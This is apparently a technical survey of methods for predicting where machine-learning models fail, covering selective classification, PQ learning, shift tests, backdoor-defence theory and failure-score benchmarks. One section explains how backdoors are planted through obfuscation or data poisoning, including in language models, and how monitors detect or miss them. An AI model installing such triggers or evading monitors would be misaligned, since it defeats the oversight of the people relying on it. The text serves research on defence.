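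In other cases the region hardly shrinks. El-Yaniv and Wiener's bound on abstention for a finite class is (|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m. It contains |H|, whereas the usual bound on errors contains ln|H|. For 2^100 candidates, limiting abstention to 1% takes about 9 × 10^31 labels, while limiting errors to 1% took 7,230. Rare failures show why so many labels can be needed. If the base model fails on exactly one of n possible inputs, each observed success rules out only one candidate, so the learner must abstain on nearly every untested input until it sees the failure. If the candidates are all rectangular failure regions and no test has failed yet, the learner must abstain on every untested input, because a small enough rectangle around any of them fits the sample.

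For linear classifiers, El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a case in which the learner abstains on every input. The inputs lie on two arcs that curve towards each other, one for each label. A straight line can always cut off the piece of arc between two neighbouring samples, so the data never determine the label of a new input. But if the inputs come from a mixture of bell curves, the abstention rate falls towards zero as the sample grows.

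A learner can easily check whether an input is in the disagreement region when the classifiers are linear. It adds the input to the sample with label 0 and checks whether a linear classifier can still fit all the labels, then does the same with label 1. If a linear classifier can fit the labels in both cases, the learner abstains.

### Few errors on new inputs, few rejections on old ones

PQ learning, which Goldwasser and colleagues introduced, allows a few errors in return for fewer abstentions. The learner receives n labelled inputs from the old distribution P and n unlabelled inputs from the new distribution Q. It outputs a classifier and a set of inputs on which to trust it, and rejects all other inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, these two shares must add up to at most ε:

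- the share of new inputs that the classifier accepts and gets wrong
- the share of old inputs that it rejects

If the classifier is the base model and each rejection raises an alarm, this is a guarantee for a runtime monitor. The first share is the fraction of all new inputs that are missed failures, so bounding it, like bounding overall error, does little to limit the miss rate when failures are rare.

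No learner can be guaranteed to reject few new inputs. If the new inputs do not overlap with the old ones, the data may not determine any of their labels, and the only safe choice may be to reject them all. The share of new inputs rejected is at most the share of old inputs rejected plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any set of inputs. If the learner rejects 1% of old inputs and the distance is 0.3, it rejects at most 31% of new ones.

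Kalai and Kanade state that PQ learning is impossible without both abstention and unlabelled new inputs. An example from Goldwasser and colleagues, restated for failures, shows how the unlabelled inputs help. Suppose a base model fails only when some setting falls in one unknown interval, and none of its test runs failed. A learner that must never be wrong would have to abstain on every untested value. But the failure interval must lie in one gap between neighbouring test runs. A PQ learner can therefore abstain on each gap that contains more than k new inputs and output "succeeds" elsewhere, making at most k errors on the new inputs.

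### The Rejectron algorithm

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, first trains a base model that fits all n labels. It then looks in H for another model that agrees with the base model on every old input in the sample but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the new ones. If it finds one, it rejects every input on which the two differ and repeats the search on the remaining inputs. It stops when no such model exists. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the new inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

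The errors are few because the true rule is itself a possible rival. If the base model were still wrong on more than ε of the new inputs, the true rule would qualify and the search would continue. The rejections of old inputs are few because Rejectron never rejects anything in the labelled sample, and a VC argument extends this to most other inputs from P. With VC dimension d, Rejectron rejects at most a share e of old inputs and is wrong on at most 2e of new ones, where

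e = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

For d = 4, as for the rectangles, reducing e to 1% at 95% confidence takes about 5.2 million labelled inputs and as many unlabelled ones. The ordinary bound with explicit constants required 18,800 labels for a 1% error rate. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because for some classes no learner can get errors and rejections below the order of √(d/n). Halving them therefore takes four times as much data, compared with roughly twice as much when the distribution stays the same.

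To find a rival, Rejectron gives each remaining new input the opposite of the base model's label. It combines these with n + 1 copies of each old input and looks for the candidate with the fewest errors on the combined set. Because of the copies, one mistake on an old input adds more errors than mistakes on all the new inputs together. No known algorithm does this search quickly in every case, because minimising errors exactly is NP-hard even for very simple classes (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026, *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*).

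Kalai and Kanade's algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, can use a weaker learner that only has to tolerate noise in one of the two labels. The algorithm separates the inputs by the base model's label and, within each group, trains classifiers to recognise inputs that clearly come from the new distribution. Kalai and Kanade prove that PQ learning is exactly as hard as learning with this one-sided noise, which still looks difficult for simple rules. An efficient PQ learner for single conditions such as "fails at night in rain" could also be used to efficiently learn lists such as "fails at night in rain, or on steep approaches in fog". These lists are called DNF formulas, and learning them efficiently was still an open problem in May 2026.

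Both algorithms assume that the true rule is in H. If the best rule in H is wrong on a share r of both old and new inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues show that no learner can guarantee that its error rate and rejection rate will both be below √(r/8), which is about 3.5% when r = 1%.

### Faster algorithms

More recent algorithms are faster because they assume a particular distribution for the old inputs. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) usually takes it to be Gaussian, or uniform over all combinations of d yes-or-no features. Its algorithm looks for a polynomial in the features whose average square is much larger on the new inputs than on the old ones. It rejects the inputs where the square exceeds a suitable threshold, because nearly all of them are outliers, and then repeats the search. For halfspaces, which are regions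 on one side of a flat boundary, the running time is d^(O(log 1/ε)). Previous PQ learners took time exponential in some power of d, even with Gaussian inputs.

*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) makes these comparisons separately for the inputs the trained classifier labels 1 and those it labels 0. Its filter removes regions that are much more common among the new inputs than among the old ones, but does not require the two distributions to match. For example, if the old inputs cover the range from −1 to 1 evenly and the new ones cover only 0 to 1, the filter removes nothing. For DNF formulas with s conditions and uniform old inputs, the running time falls from about d^(√s) to d^(O(log² s)).

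The guarantee also covers cases where no rule in the class is perfect, but it can be weak in those cases. Suppose the best rule is wrong on 1% of both old and new inputs, and the user allows the learner to reject 10% of old inputs. The bound on errors among new inputs is then 1% + (1% + 1%)/0.1 = 21%, plus ε.

Klivans, Patel and colleagues instead let the learner request labels for inputs of its choice before the new inputs arrive. Engineers with a simulator can often do this, since they can run the base model on whatever settings they like. This access gives an efficient PQ learner for halfspaces without any assumption about either distribution, though real failure regions may not be halfspaces.

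### Robots that stop

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to robots that imitate an expert over many steps. The learner gets the expert's observations and actions in the old environment, but only the observations in the new one. For example, a car maker might have full data from its own fleet but only dashcam footage from another city.

The SeqRejectron algorithm chooses one policy that matches all the expert's recorded actions, and a small set of other matching policies to serve as validators. The robot follows the chosen policy and stops as soon as any validator would act differently. The number of validators depends on the error and confidence the user wants, but not on the length of a run or the number of candidate policies. Applying Rejectron separately at each of H steps would require about H² times as much data. SeqRejectron avoids this increase by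 checking whole runs.

The theorem bounds the share of runs on which the robot stops in the old environment and its extra cost in the new one, as a share of the highest possible cost of a run. With 2^100 candidate policies, keeping both below 10% at 95% confidence takes about 195,000 labelled runs and 2.6 million unlabelled ones. Only costs before the stop count, so the bound excludes any harm caused by stopping, such as a crash after a car halts on a motorway.

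### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) lets the learner reject the new distribution as a whole. If it accepts, its error on the new inputs must be at most ε. If the old and new distributions are identical, it must accept. Each condition holds with probability at least 1 − δ. In the threshold example, the learner could count the new inputs that fall into the gap and accept the batch if there are few enough.

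This leaves largely open when a learner must accept a changed distribution. One of the paper's methods averages products of up to k features and rejects if any average differs noticeably between the old and new inputs. Goel, Shetty and colleagues note that such a test may reject after a shift much smaller than ε. Their version accepts whenever the total variation distance is below a constant times ε. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2024) gives learners that accept whenever the shift is benign, for some geometric classes and when the new inputs are neither too spread out nor too tightly clustered.

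Klivans, Patel and colleagues prove that when the learner may assume nothing about the old distribution, giving a single verdict on a whole batch is as hard as giving a verdict on each input, up to polynomial factors in running time. When a batch learner rejects, it has found a difference between the old and new distributions. Their algorithm uses such differences to divide the input space until, in each part, the batch learner accepts, nearly all the inputs are new, or nearly all are old. Abstaining only in the parts where nearly all the inputs are new gives a PQ learner.

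Even when the training distribution is convenient, certifying a shifted batch can be much harder than ordinary learning. The 2023 paper gives monotone rules as an example. In these rules, switching a feature on can change the output in only one direction, as when adding a hazard never makes a failing model succeed. With uniform inputs, ordinary learning takes roughly 2^(√d) time, while any learner that meets the two conditions above takes at least 2^(cd) for some constant c.

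### Tests for harmful shift

A more modest goal is to test for evidence that a shift matters to a particular model. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) turns the idea behind Rejectron into such a test, called Detectron. It trains new classifiers to agree with the base model on the training data but disagree with it on a small batch of new inputs. For comparison, it does the same with a batch of held-out inputs from the original distribution. The test flags a shift if disagreement is much easier to achieve on the new batch, because this suggests that the training data determine those labels less well.

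Detectron can work with as few as ten new inputs, whereas an earlier method took about 200 to detect several artificial shifts in images. But the absence of an alarm does not certify the model. If the base model fails on 20% of new inputs, a batch of ten has an 11% chance of containing no failures. An alarm does not prove harm either, because Ginsberg and colleagues proved that enough extra disagreement implies a shift, not that accuracy has fallen. Their theorem also requires some new inputs that were not used to train the classifiers, while the practical test trains on the whole batch to save data.

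### What modern networks do to the assumptions

The guarantees for selective classification and PQ learning depend on a class H that contains the true rule but is small enough for the data to rule out most alternatives. A large network can usually fit its training set in many ways that differ on new inputs. A class of such networks is more likely to contain a good rule, but its disagreement region can cover almost everything outside the sample. For a class with a VC dimension of one million, the formula for Rejectron requires about 2.3 trillion labelled inputs to reduce e to 1%. Ginsberg and colleagues also object that Rejectron has no way to control overfitting. They require rival classifiers to perform about as well as the base model on held-out old inputs, which is sensible but has no comparable guarantee.

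A smaller class is more likely to leave out the true rule. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv (2017) address this in *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* by keeping every candidate whose error on the sample is close to the lowest. With high probability, wherever these candidates all agree, they give the same answer as the best candidate in the class. But the best candidate may be wrong there, and after a shift all the new inputs could be ones it gets wrong. Checking whether the candidates agree on a single input also requires solving a difficult training problem with a constraint on that input's label, which Gelbhart and El-Yaniv suggest approximating.

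The assumption that unlabelled new inputs are available is easier to meet for some systems than for others. A company that runs a chatbot has logs of recent prompts and can recompute the rejected region every day. A robot on its first day in a new building has no such record, and a monitor that must respond to each input immediately cannot wait for a batch. Goldwasser and colleagues note that rejections can be useful even in hindsight, for instance if they reveal a cluster of unusual lung scans. One learner can also cover several new distributions by training on a mixture of them, but with nine new sites, the permitted ε falls to a tenth of its value and the data requirement grows about a hundredfold.

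### Why an abstention region is not a failure map

When the assumptions hold, a perfect selective classifier abstains on every input the base model gets wrong, but it also abstains on many inputs the base model gets right. In the threshold example, the gap is on average four times as long as the failure region inside it. The difference can be much larger in practice. Goldwasser and colleagues trained SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to abstain, on eight lower-case handwritten letters. It abstained on 21% of ordinary lower-case images, although a simple network in the same experiment misclassified only 1.3% of such images.

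On a test set in which half of the letters were capitals, SelectiveNet rejected 46% of images and had an error rate of 0.8%. These figures imply that it rejected about 71% of the capitals. It therefore protected its users well against this shift without training on any of the new images. But a developer could not tell from the rejections which capitals the network would have misread.

To find that out, engineers have to collect labels inside the abstention region. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv explain that many active learning algorithms do the same, because labels outside the region would not rule out any remaining candidate. In the threshold example, each label at the midpoint of the gap halves it, so ten such labels make it about a thousand times shorter.

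## Inputs or failures chosen by an adversary

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical tax authority that buys a model to screen filings for fraud. The model is 90% accurate on random filings, but its developer has built in a backdoor, so that a small secret change to any fraudulent filing, such as abbreviating the street address in a particular way, gets the filing approved. The developer sells these changes to tax evaders. Testing on random filings is very unlikely to reveal the backdoor, because filings with the right change almost never occur by chance.

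### Why a small average error is not enough

Suppose an input consists of 100 yes-or-no features and all 2^100 combinations are equally likely. If a failure predictor misses a failure on only one input in a million, users who meet random inputs are fairly safe. But that is still about 10^24 inputs, and an attacker needs only one. An attacker who can see whether each attempt worked would find one after about a million random guesses on average. To show with 95% confidence that guessing takes at least a trillion attempts on average, testers would need to try about 3 trillion random inputs without finding a miss, which is more than the number of attempts they want to show an attacker would need.

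Attackers can often do better by making a small change to an ordinary input. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) studies inputs spread evenly over the surface of a high-dimensional sphere. For any model with a given error rate, the average distance from an input to the nearest error is largest when the errors form a cap around one pole. But nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator, so even a cap that covers little of the surface extends almost to the equator. On a sphere of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions, an error rate of 1% puts the nearest error at an average distance of at most 0.023, while two random inputs are about 1.4 apart. Cutting the error rate to one in a million raises the limit to only about 0.048. Real data may have enough structure that this argument doesn't apply, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out.

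The PQ guarantee still holds if an adversary picks the new inputs, but it allows errors on a small share of them, and the learner needs a sample of them first.

### Learning a failure region exactly

To leave an attacker no unmapped failures to find, a failure map must be right on every input. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) call this exact learning in *Beyond Statistical Learning* and show that it is equivalent to doing well under every possible distribution of inputs.

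Their lower bound depends on p, the smallest probability, over all pairs of candidate rules in H, that the two rules disagree about a random input. With fewer than 1/(2p) random examples, any learner has at least a 25% chance of failing to identify the true rule, for at least one rule in H. This follows from considering the two most similar candidates, which disagree with probability p. The chance that none of n random examples falls where they disagree is at least 1 − np, which is more than half when n is below 1/(2p). When none does, the learner gets the same data whichever of the two rules is true, so its answer is wrong for at least one of them. For one of the two rules, the learner therefore fails at least a quarter of the time.

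Suppose the candidates for a failure map include "the model never fails" and "the model fails on this one input". With 2^100 equally likely inputs, p is 2^−100, and the bound is 2^99 random tests, or about 6 × 10^29.

The bound can also be very high when failures are common. György and colleagues treat the features as the digits of two binary numbers, here with 50 digits each. Consider two possible rules for when a model fails. Under one, it fails when the first number is larger than the second, and under the other, it also fails when the numbers are equal. The model fails on about half of all inputs under both rules, but telling them apart reliably takes at least 2^49 random examples, about 560 trillion. Both rules are linear classifiers, for which the earlier formula with explicit constants requires only about 421,000 examples to get the average error below 1%.

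György and colleagues prove that learners with certain symmetries can't favour the true rule from the start, as another learner might by luck. Swapping the two numbers and flipping every label turns "at least as large" into "larger", so a learner that treats the two numbers alike and the two labels alike favours neither rule. The result applies to standard feed-forward networks trained by gradient descent.

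For any linear rule on 100 features, a well-chosen set of at most 202 examples is enough for the maximum-margin classifier, a standard learner, to find the rule exactly. But choosing that set requires knowing the rule. Checking whether a learned map is exact can also be very hard. For the number comparison, it might require running a network on all 2^100 inputs.

### A game with a hidden trigger

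A runtime monitor only has to judge the inputs that arrive. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study how much easier this is, using a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a class H.
2. A random draw from the distribution determines the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function from H. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
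4. The defender receives either f and a random input, or the altered function and the trigger, with equal probability, and has to tell which.

The defender can read the full description of the function it receives and see its outputs on random inputs. If f is always right, the trigger is an input on which the altered function fails, and the defender acts as a runtime monitor.

The trigger has to be random, and the attacker must choose f before seeing it. Otherwise the attacker could win even with very simple functions, such as those that output 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. The attacker would choose the f that outputs 1 on the trigger, then move the 1 to a random input. Whether given the original function or the altered one, the defender would see a function that outputs 1 on a random input, together with an input on which it outputs 0.

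#### With unlimited computation

If H has VC dimension d, a defender with unlimited computing power can win with probability at least 1 − 15dε. Against some attackers, no defender can win with probability above 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, or 1/2 if that is higher. If d = 4 and alterations affect at most one input in a million (ε = 10⁻⁶), the defender can limit its losses to 0.006% of games. With the same ε and d equal to one million, it can win only about half its games in the worst case.

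The defender wins by relearning the function. It labels about 1/(5ε) random inputs (200,000 in this example) with the function it was given. At least 80% of samples this small contain no altered input. From these labels, the defender predicts the output on the input it has to judge. It repeats this with fresh samples and rejects the input if most predictions differ from the given function's output. This works because an altered function this close to f must be unusual for its class, and relearning usually restores the normal output.

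A large VC dimension helps the attacker because H then contains every labelling of some large set of inputs. The attacker can concentrate the distribution on that set and change only the trigger's label. The altered function then looks as normal as the original.

#### With limited computation

The predictor in this strategy takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that it can be replaced by any efficient PAC learner for H, meaning one whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. So if H can be learned efficiently, it can also be defended efficiently, provided that ε is small enough.

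A class of functions can be efficiently defendable without being efficiently learnable, at least when programs can consult a huge table of random bits. Christiano and colleagues construct functions that read their outputs from different parts of such a table. No efficient algorithm can learn them, but defence is trivial because any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker cannot make any permitted alteration. In a second version, each function can also have one exceptional input written into its description. The attacker can now alter a function, but the defender only has to check whether the input is the exceptional one. These examples are contrived, and the paper leaves open the problem of finding a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

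Efficient defence is impossible for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which can express practically any fast computation, if two cryptographic assumptions hold. One is that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. The other is that programs can be obfuscated so well that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs an obfuscated version came from.

The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look like coin tosses to anyone without its secret key, and obfuscates a program that computes it. To make the altered version, the attacker removes from the key the information needed to compute the output on the trigger, writes the opposite output into the program, and obfuscates the result. The two programs differ only on the trigger, where an efficient defender cannot tell the true output from a coin toss, so it cannot do noticeably better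 than guessing which program it has.

The obstacle is purely computational. The class of circuits describable in a billion bits has a VC dimension of at most a billion. If the attacker changes one such circuit's output on a single input out of 2^100, a defender with unlimited computing power loses with probability about 10^−20.

### Decision trees

A decision tree tests one feature of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. Christiano and colleagues show that if all inputs are equally likely, a defender only has to follow the input through the tree once and count the different features tested along the way. If the path tests k different features, a fraction 2^−k of all inputs reaches that leaf. The defender rejects the input if this fraction is at most δ/s, where s is the largest number of leaves a tree may have and δ is the acceptable probability of error.

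With s = 1,000 and δ = 1%, the defender rejects any input that passes 17 or more different tests. False alarms are rare because each leaf that deep receives at most 0.001% of inputs, so even 1,000 of them receive at most 1% together. The altered tree is wrong about every input that shares the trigger's leaf in both the original and the altered tree. The share of such inputs is at least the product of the two leaves' shares, so if ε is below (δ/s)², or one in 10 billion here, at least one of the two leaves must receive less than 0.001% of inputs. A random trigger rarely lands in such a small leaf of the original tree, so the small leaf is almost always in the altered tree, and the defender rejects the trigger.

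The check uses no examples, while any learner for such trees needs many. It examines how the tree computes its answer, which Christiano and colleagues call a mechanistic defence. They also show that a similar method for formulas built from logical gates, which looks for inputs that send a gate an unusual combination of signals, can fail. Their example is a formula that is wrong on only one input, even though random inputs produce each combination at each gate at least an eighth of the time. Simplifying the formula first would expose the rare case.

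### Recognising one failure and mapping them all

Suppose an attacker takes a function from a class with VC dimension 4 and alters it on one of 2^100 inputs. If any input could be the altered one, finding it by random testing alone takes at least 2^99 tests. But a defender who receives the altered input can recognise it about 99.99% of the time by repeatedly relearning the function from samples of about 120,000 inputs. The defender labels these inputs with the altered function, so it doesn't need to know the correct outputs.

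Running this monitor on every input would turn it into a map, but there are too many inputs. Its guarantee also averages over random triggers, so the map could be wrong about particular triggers. A defender who inspects the model without a suspicious input sometimes cannot even tell that it has a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved this in 2022 for some models under cryptographic assumptions, which is why Christiano and colleagues let the defender see an input.

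The monitor's advantage is much smaller when the attacker can choose the input. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) considers attackers who can change an ordinary input by up to some distance r. A detector withstands them if it labels the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels each changed version. Tramèr proves that such a detector can be turned into a classifier that labels every input correctly after changes of up to r/2. When the detector rejects an input, the classifier searches within r/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and uses that input's label. The search always succeeds because the original is within that distance. The label is correct because any input the search finds is within r of the original.

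This search is usually too slow to run, but it needs no extra data. Detection therefore takes about as much data as classification, though it may take less computation. Tramèr applied the result to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. Later tests broke many of these detectors completely.

Checking a model's output on a single input chosen by an attacker can still take less work than rebuilding the model if engineers know enough about the task. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues assume that the correct output is close to a linear function of n features and that inputs are spread evenly over a convex region. Their method draws two random points on a line with the suspicious input and extrapolates from the model's outputs at those points to the input. Each point on its own is a typical input, so a model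 that is accurate on most inputs is probably accurate on both. The method repeats this several times and takes the median of the extrapolated values. An engineer could raise an alarm whenever the median differs too much from the model's output on the suspicious input.

The method needs no labelled examples. The number of times it runs the model does not grow with n, whereas learning a new linear function takes a number of examples proportional to n. However, extrapolation magnifies errors. With 100 features, guaranteeing a result within 0.1 of the correct value requires the model to be within 0.00005 on most inputs.

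### Failures that arise in ordinary training

Christiano and colleagues use backdoors as an analogy for an AI system that behaves well in training and badly elsewhere. They point out that the analogy is imperfect because a backdoor's trigger is random, whereas the inputs on which an ordinarily trained model fails depend on its architecture and data. Relearning the model may then reproduce the failure, because a similar learning process caused it. A mechanistic defence might transfer better to such failures, but few examples exist.

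The bounds also require failures to be very rare. Even with a VC dimension (d) of 4, the guarantee of 1 − 15dε is no better than a coin toss once the altered function differs from the original on 0.83% of inputs (ε). Many of the base models in earlier sections fail far more often than that.

The impossibility result for circuits doesn't carry over directly either. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their cryptographic construction, although a trained network may be hard to interpret in a looser sense. Developers also have the training data and a record of the training process. In the construction, a defender with the secret key could easily find the trigger.

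*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related result for attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training on m such examples installs a trigger condition, the training procedure is a learner for that condition. A defender with m labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same procedure and use the resulting model to recognise triggers. An attacker therefore cannot install a condition in this way if it is too hard to learn.

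Kaneko trained four language models to give a fixed reply whenever a list of 16 numbers met a secret condition. When the condition depended on the number in one secret position, the attacker's models reached a balanced accuracy of 86 to 94% on new lists, and separately trained defenders reached 85 to 93%. When it depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both stayed at about 50%, even though the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

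The weighted sum also shows that ordinary training can produce failures that are hard to predict. The models were wrong on about half of the new lists. Because there are only two possible answers, predicting which lists they get wrong is as hard as learning the secret condition.

When the condition can be learned, the remaining difficulty is getting representative examples of triggers. In another experiment, a text met the condition if it contained every string in a secret set. Kaneko searched the altered model for likely triggers and labelled them by the model's replies. With three to eight strings, defenders needed roughly three times as many of these examples as they did typical inputs with correct labels. With ten strings, most runs had not reached 95% accuracy after 10,000 examples.

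## Benchmarks on image classifiers

Image classifiers are the easiest base models for testing failure predictors because every test image has a known label. Researchers freeze a trained classifier, score each test image for its risk of error, and use the labels to identify which images the classifier got wrong. They measure how well the scores rank errors above correct answers. Two large comparisons from 2022 found no method that consistently beat a score every classifier already provides, and results from 2026 change this conclusion only slightly.

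### The softmax baseline

A classifier computes a number, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The classifier outputs the class with the largest probability, and the baseline failure score is one minus that probability.

Neural networks are often overconfident, but this doesn't necessarily lower the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) gives an example of two models with the same labels and the same AUROC of 0.82, even though one model's confidence is 45 percentage points too high on average.

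### Learning the probability of the true class

Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) object in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* that the largest probability tends to be high even when the classifier is wrong. They prefer the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. If this is above 1/2, no other class can have more, so the classifier is right. With K classes, if it is below 1/K, some other class must have more, so the classifier is wrong. Between these values, the classifier can be right or wrong. A classifier that gives a picture of a cat 40% for "cat" is right if "dog" gets 35% and wrong if "dog" gets 45%.

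Nobody knows the true class of a new image, so Corbière and colleagues train a second network, ConfidNet, to estimate the probability that the classifier assigns to that class. ConfidNet takes the classifier's internal features as input, and training minimises the squared difference between its output and that probability. The classifier does not change. The argument about 1/2 and 1/K applies to the exact probability, so it guarantees nothing about ConfidNet's estimate.

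ConfidNet had a higher AUROC than the softmax baseline in all six experiments, by 0.002 to 0.007. Average precision at detecting errors, which summarizes precision across alarm thresholds, rose from 45% to 50% on CIFAR-10 and from 38% to 57% for a simple network on the handwritten digits of MNIST.

An accurate classifier gives ConfidNet few errors to learn from, especially on the images used to train the classifier. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the classifier was right on 95.6% of its training images but 66% of held-out ones. Corbière and colleagues therefore tried training ConfidNet on a held-out tenth of the data. This made almost no difference on CIFAR-100, where the 5,000 held-out images contained about 1,700 errors. But on MNIST, the simple network's average precision fell from 57% to 33%. The classifiers there were more than 97% accurate, so the 6,000 held-out images contained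 fewer than 180 errors.

Training on the true class probability makes better use of scarce errors than training on whether the classifier was right or wrong. On CIFAR-10, average precision was 50% with the probability and 48% with right-or-wrong labels. Corbière and colleagues suggest that the probability gives finer information about each prediction, so even a correct answer can indicate how close the classifier came to failing.

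### Risk and coverage

A classifier can use a failure score to decide when to abstain. Coverage is the share of images it accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among them. A risk-coverage curve plots this error rate as the classifier accepts more images, starting with those it is most confident about. The area under the curve, AURC, is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

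AURC and AUROC can disagree. Suppose a classifier labels ten images, ranked from most to least confident:

| Case | Positions of the errors | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 10 | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.11 |
| B | 4 and 5 | 0.38 | 0.194 | 0.13 |
| C | 9 and 10 | 1.00 | 0.031 | 0.03 |
| D | 9 | 0.89 | 0.021 | 0.02 |

Cases A and B have the same number of errors. A has the better AUROC, but B has the better AURC, because an error on the most confident image makes the selective risk 100% at the lowest coverage and keeps it high as coverage begins to increase. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that AURC gives such errors too much weight. The paper proposes AUGRC, which divides the number of accepted errors by the total number of images instead of the number accepted. In a benchmark with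 13 confidence scores, switching to AUGRC substantially changed the ranking of methods on five of six datasets.

Cases C and D show how accuracy matters. AUROC is higher in C, where the classifier makes an extra error that is easy to detect, but most users would prefer D. Bernhardt and colleagues use AUROC to judge the failure score separately from the classifier. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, use AURC because some methods change the classifier as well as the score, and users care how many errors go undetected.

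Whether ConfidNet or Monte Carlo dropout ranks higher can depend on whether they are compared by AUROC or AURC. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network many times with random units switched off and averages the softmax probabilities. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Jaeger and colleagues found that ConfidNet had the higher AUROC, but dropout had the better AURC because it also made the classifier more accurate.

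### The two comparisons from 2022

Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine scores on six sets of medical images, including tissue slides, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans and photographs of retinas. The test images came from the same source as the training images, except in one set of tissue slides, where they came from different hospitals. Besides the softmax baseline and ConfidNet, the methods included Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of several networks, and TrustScore, which compares an image's distance to the predicted class with its distance to the nearest other class.

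No method consistently beat softmax, and repeating most of the comparison with two other network architectures gave the same result. Ensembles were more accurate than single networks but not consistently better at ranking their own errors. TrustScore did much worse than softmax on kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the network's features separated the classes less clearly.

The AUROC was above 0.75 on every dataset, but a detector with such an AUROC can still miss many errors. If the scores of errors and correct answers follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.75 misses about 45% of errors at a false-alarm rate of 20%. Bernhardt and colleagues measured the miss rate at this false-alarm rate and found it very high on most datasets.

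Jaeger and colleagues tested more kinds of failure, using six datasets and several types of shift. Some test images came from new sub-classes, such as a breed of ape missing from the training pictures of apes. Others had one of 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths. A third group showed classes that the network was not trained on. The table gives the AURC in per cent for some of the tests with a convolutional network, the older standard design for image classifiers.

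| Test images | Softmax | Softmax with dropout | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras, no shift | 6.2 | 5.3 | 14.3 |
| Wildlife cameras, new sub-classes | 7.0 | 6.6 | 14.4 |
| Tissue slides, no shift | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Tissue slides, new sub-classes | 14.3 | 15.1 | 13.2 |
| CIFAR-100, no shift | 7.0 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 28.9 | 26.9 | 29.0 |
| CIFAR-10, no shift | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
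| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 9.3 | 8.1 | 8.9 |

ConfidNet performed best on the tissue slides, but its AURC on the wildlife images was more than twice that of softmax. Jaeger and colleagues concluded that no method from the literature outperformed softmax across a realistic range of failures. They also count the version with dropout as a softmax baseline, although it runs the network 50 times for each image.

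Methods designed to detect unusual inputs did best when the new classes were very different from the old ones, but they usually did worse under milder shifts. One such method measures how far an image's features are from those of the known classes. When a vision transformer trained on some house-number digits was given the others, this method had an AURC of 12.4%, compared with 14.7% for softmax. On new sub-classes of CIFAR-100, its AURC was 15.8%, compared with 7.0% for softmax.

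Some earlier comparisons may also have underestimated softmax because of rounding error. When a network is very confident, standard 32-bit precision can round different probabilities to exactly 1, which loses their order. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit precision raised the AUROC of softmax from 0.859 to 0.949. This gain is far larger than most differences between methods.

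### Results from 2026

Later comparisons mostly agree with those from 2022. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, cite a 2026 benchmark on medical images under realistic shifts in which no single score dominated. In the small study *ShiftGuard*, which used one network trained on CIFAR-10, softmax had an AUROC of 0.923, compared with 0.881 for a combined score that included a distance between features.

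The main exception is Shin and Kim's CANARY, which combines softmax with the one feature distance they had found useful. They tested five networks, each on 77 shifted versions of ImageNet, and compared CANARY with 19 other scores. CANARY matched or beat softmax in 382 of the 385 tests, as measured by an AURC adjusted for accuracy, and was negligibly worse in the other three. TrustScore matched or beat softmax in only 130 tests, and in its worst test its AUROC was 0.13 lower than softmax's.

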